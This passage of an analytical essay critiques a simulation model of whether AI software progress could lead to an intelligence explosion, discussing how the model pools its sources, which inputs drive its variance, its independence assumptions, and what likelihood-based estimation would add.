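| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training improvements that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The preferred source infers the fall in compute from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period. The last source attributes most of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more as compute increases, and only a factor of about 2.6 to changes that help equally at any scale.

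The weighted average of the four rates is 0.92. Tadepalli makes this the median of a log-normal distribution and sets its width to the weighted average of the sources' widths, a standard deviation of 0.40 on the logarithmic scale. That width leaves out the disagreement between the sources. The lowest source has a weight of one sixth, but its rate of 0.09 is almost six standard deviations below the median, so the simulation almost never draws a value that low.

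A mixture would preserve the disagreement between sources. For each sample, the modeller picks a source at random according to its weight, then draws from that source's distribution. The next table compares this and two other choices with Tadepalli's, using his distribution for research input growth throughout.

| How the modeller combines the sources | Median efficiency returns | Share of draws above one |
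|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's pool | 1.07 | 56% |
| Mixture of the four distributions | 1.11 | 57% |
| Geometric average of the rates, same weights and width | 0.83 | 34% |
| Tadepalli's pool without the lowest source | 1.26 | 70% |

The mixture hardly changes the share above one, but it lowers the bottom of the 95% interval for efficiency returns from 0.45 to about 0.07. The geometric average moves the median below the threshold. Tadepalli rejects a logarithmic pool of the distributions because it would also weight each source by its precision, and the source with the lowest estimate reports no interval. That objection holds for precision weighting, but a geometric average with fixed weights does not need the missing interval.

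The mixture represents the evidence better because the lowest estimate may reflect a real possibility and not just a noisy measurement. If most efficiency gains require ever more compute, they might largely stop in the model's scenario, where compute is fixed. Efficiency returns would then be about 0.1.

### What the 200,000 draws show

In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%. Both exceed one in 49% of draws, only capability returns do in 37%, only efficiency returns do in 7%, and neither does in 7%.

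The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he cautions that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy for a precise probability even if the model is right. With so many draws, the sampling error is about a tenth of a percentage point, much smaller than the effect of pooling the sources differently. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

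To see which inputs matter most, he calculates how much knowing each one exactly would reduce the variance in the outcome, on average. The outcome is one if both conditions hold and zero otherwise. Knowing efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance, knowing research input growth 11%, and knowing any one of the other four inputs 2% or less. Knowing all five inputs except efficiency growth would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs.

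These shares depend on the ranges too. When Tadepalli sorts the draws by efficiency growth, none of the slowest fifth leads to an explosion. This follows almost directly from the lower bound of 0.64 he chose for research input growth. Efficiency growth in the slowest fifth is below about 0.65, so efficiency returns can barely exceed one.

The lower bound is open to dispute, because Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow at about 23% a year (0.21 log units), far more slowly than at the leading companies. Extending the log-uniform range down to 0.21 would raise the share of draws with efficiency returns above one from 56% to 83%. It would also cut the share of variance in log efficiency returns that efficiency growth accounts for from 85% to about 40%. Variance shares show which of the modeller's chosen ranges matters most, so they are a guide to what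 to measure only if those ranges are reasonable.

The range for another input, how far efficiency could eventually improve, was chosen informally. Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about possible gains and had others review the results. In a discussion of the paper, one of the two researchers agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range used in their simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on dramatic explosions.

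### What independent draws assume

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. Independence is a claim about the quantities as well as the sources, and some of these quantities are connected. He calculates software's share of horizon growth as

s = g_alg / (g_alg + ln 4.5)

where g_alg is the rate of algorithmic progress and 4.5 the yearly growth factor of training compute. If algorithmic progress is faster than expected, both s and efficiency growth should be higher. Setting g_alg to the ends of the range for efficiency growth gives an s of 0.22 or 0.57. The two conditions should therefore hold or fail together more often than in the simulation.

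Horizon growth and k are also both estimated from METR's tasks. If the recorded human times overstate task length more for longer tasks, horizon growth will look too fast and k too low. The capability returns depend on their product, so the errors partly cancel. Drawing the two independently ignores this cancellation and probably exaggerates the uncertainty about capability returns.

If one condition holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%, both hold in between 41% and 56% of draws, however the two conditions are related. Tadepalli's headline figure of 49% is slightly above the 48% that independence would give, because research input growth appears in both ratios. The choice of ranges therefore matters more here than the assumption of independence.

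### What a likelihood would add

Tadepalli's sources contain data, but the simulation does not test whether a combination of inputs could have produced the history of AI progress. The estimates also cover different periods. Staff growth covers mainly the years since late 2022, the preferred efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency estimates go back to 2012. A likelihood would make combinations of λ and β less probable if they fit poorly with research input and efficiency measured over the same years.

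Even a long data series may give an imprecise estimate without a prior. Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to 66 yearly changes in American productivity and estimated an r of 0.245, with a standard error of 17.4. The error was so large because some resampled data sets gave a λ close to zero or negative, and a negative λ would mean that more research slows progress. When they kept only the fits with a positive λ, the standard error fell to 0.056. That restriction acts as a bounded prior. It is defensible, but it assumes that this measure of research input affects productivity at all, which the data could not establish.

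The choice of field would also matter for AI. The next table shows the results of updating the log-uniform prior on 0.4 to 3.6, using each published interval as a likelihood. This is only an illustration, because Ho and Whitfill's intervals already include a prior.

| Evidence used | Probability that r exceeds one |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Computer chess | 10% |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 77% |
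| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 97% |

The prior has little influence once the modeller decides which field resembles future AI research. A hierarchical model of the fields could avoid that decision. But there are only three fields, the minimum for using a uniform prior on the spread between them, so the prior on that spread would strongly influence the results.

Separating λ from β requires data in which the inputs vary separately. In the American series, research input and productivity had a correlation of 0.974, which left the equivalent of about three observations for estimating the two exponents. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. This experiment could show directly whether progress continues when compute is scarce, but few organisations have the resources to test the results at the scale of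 the largest models.
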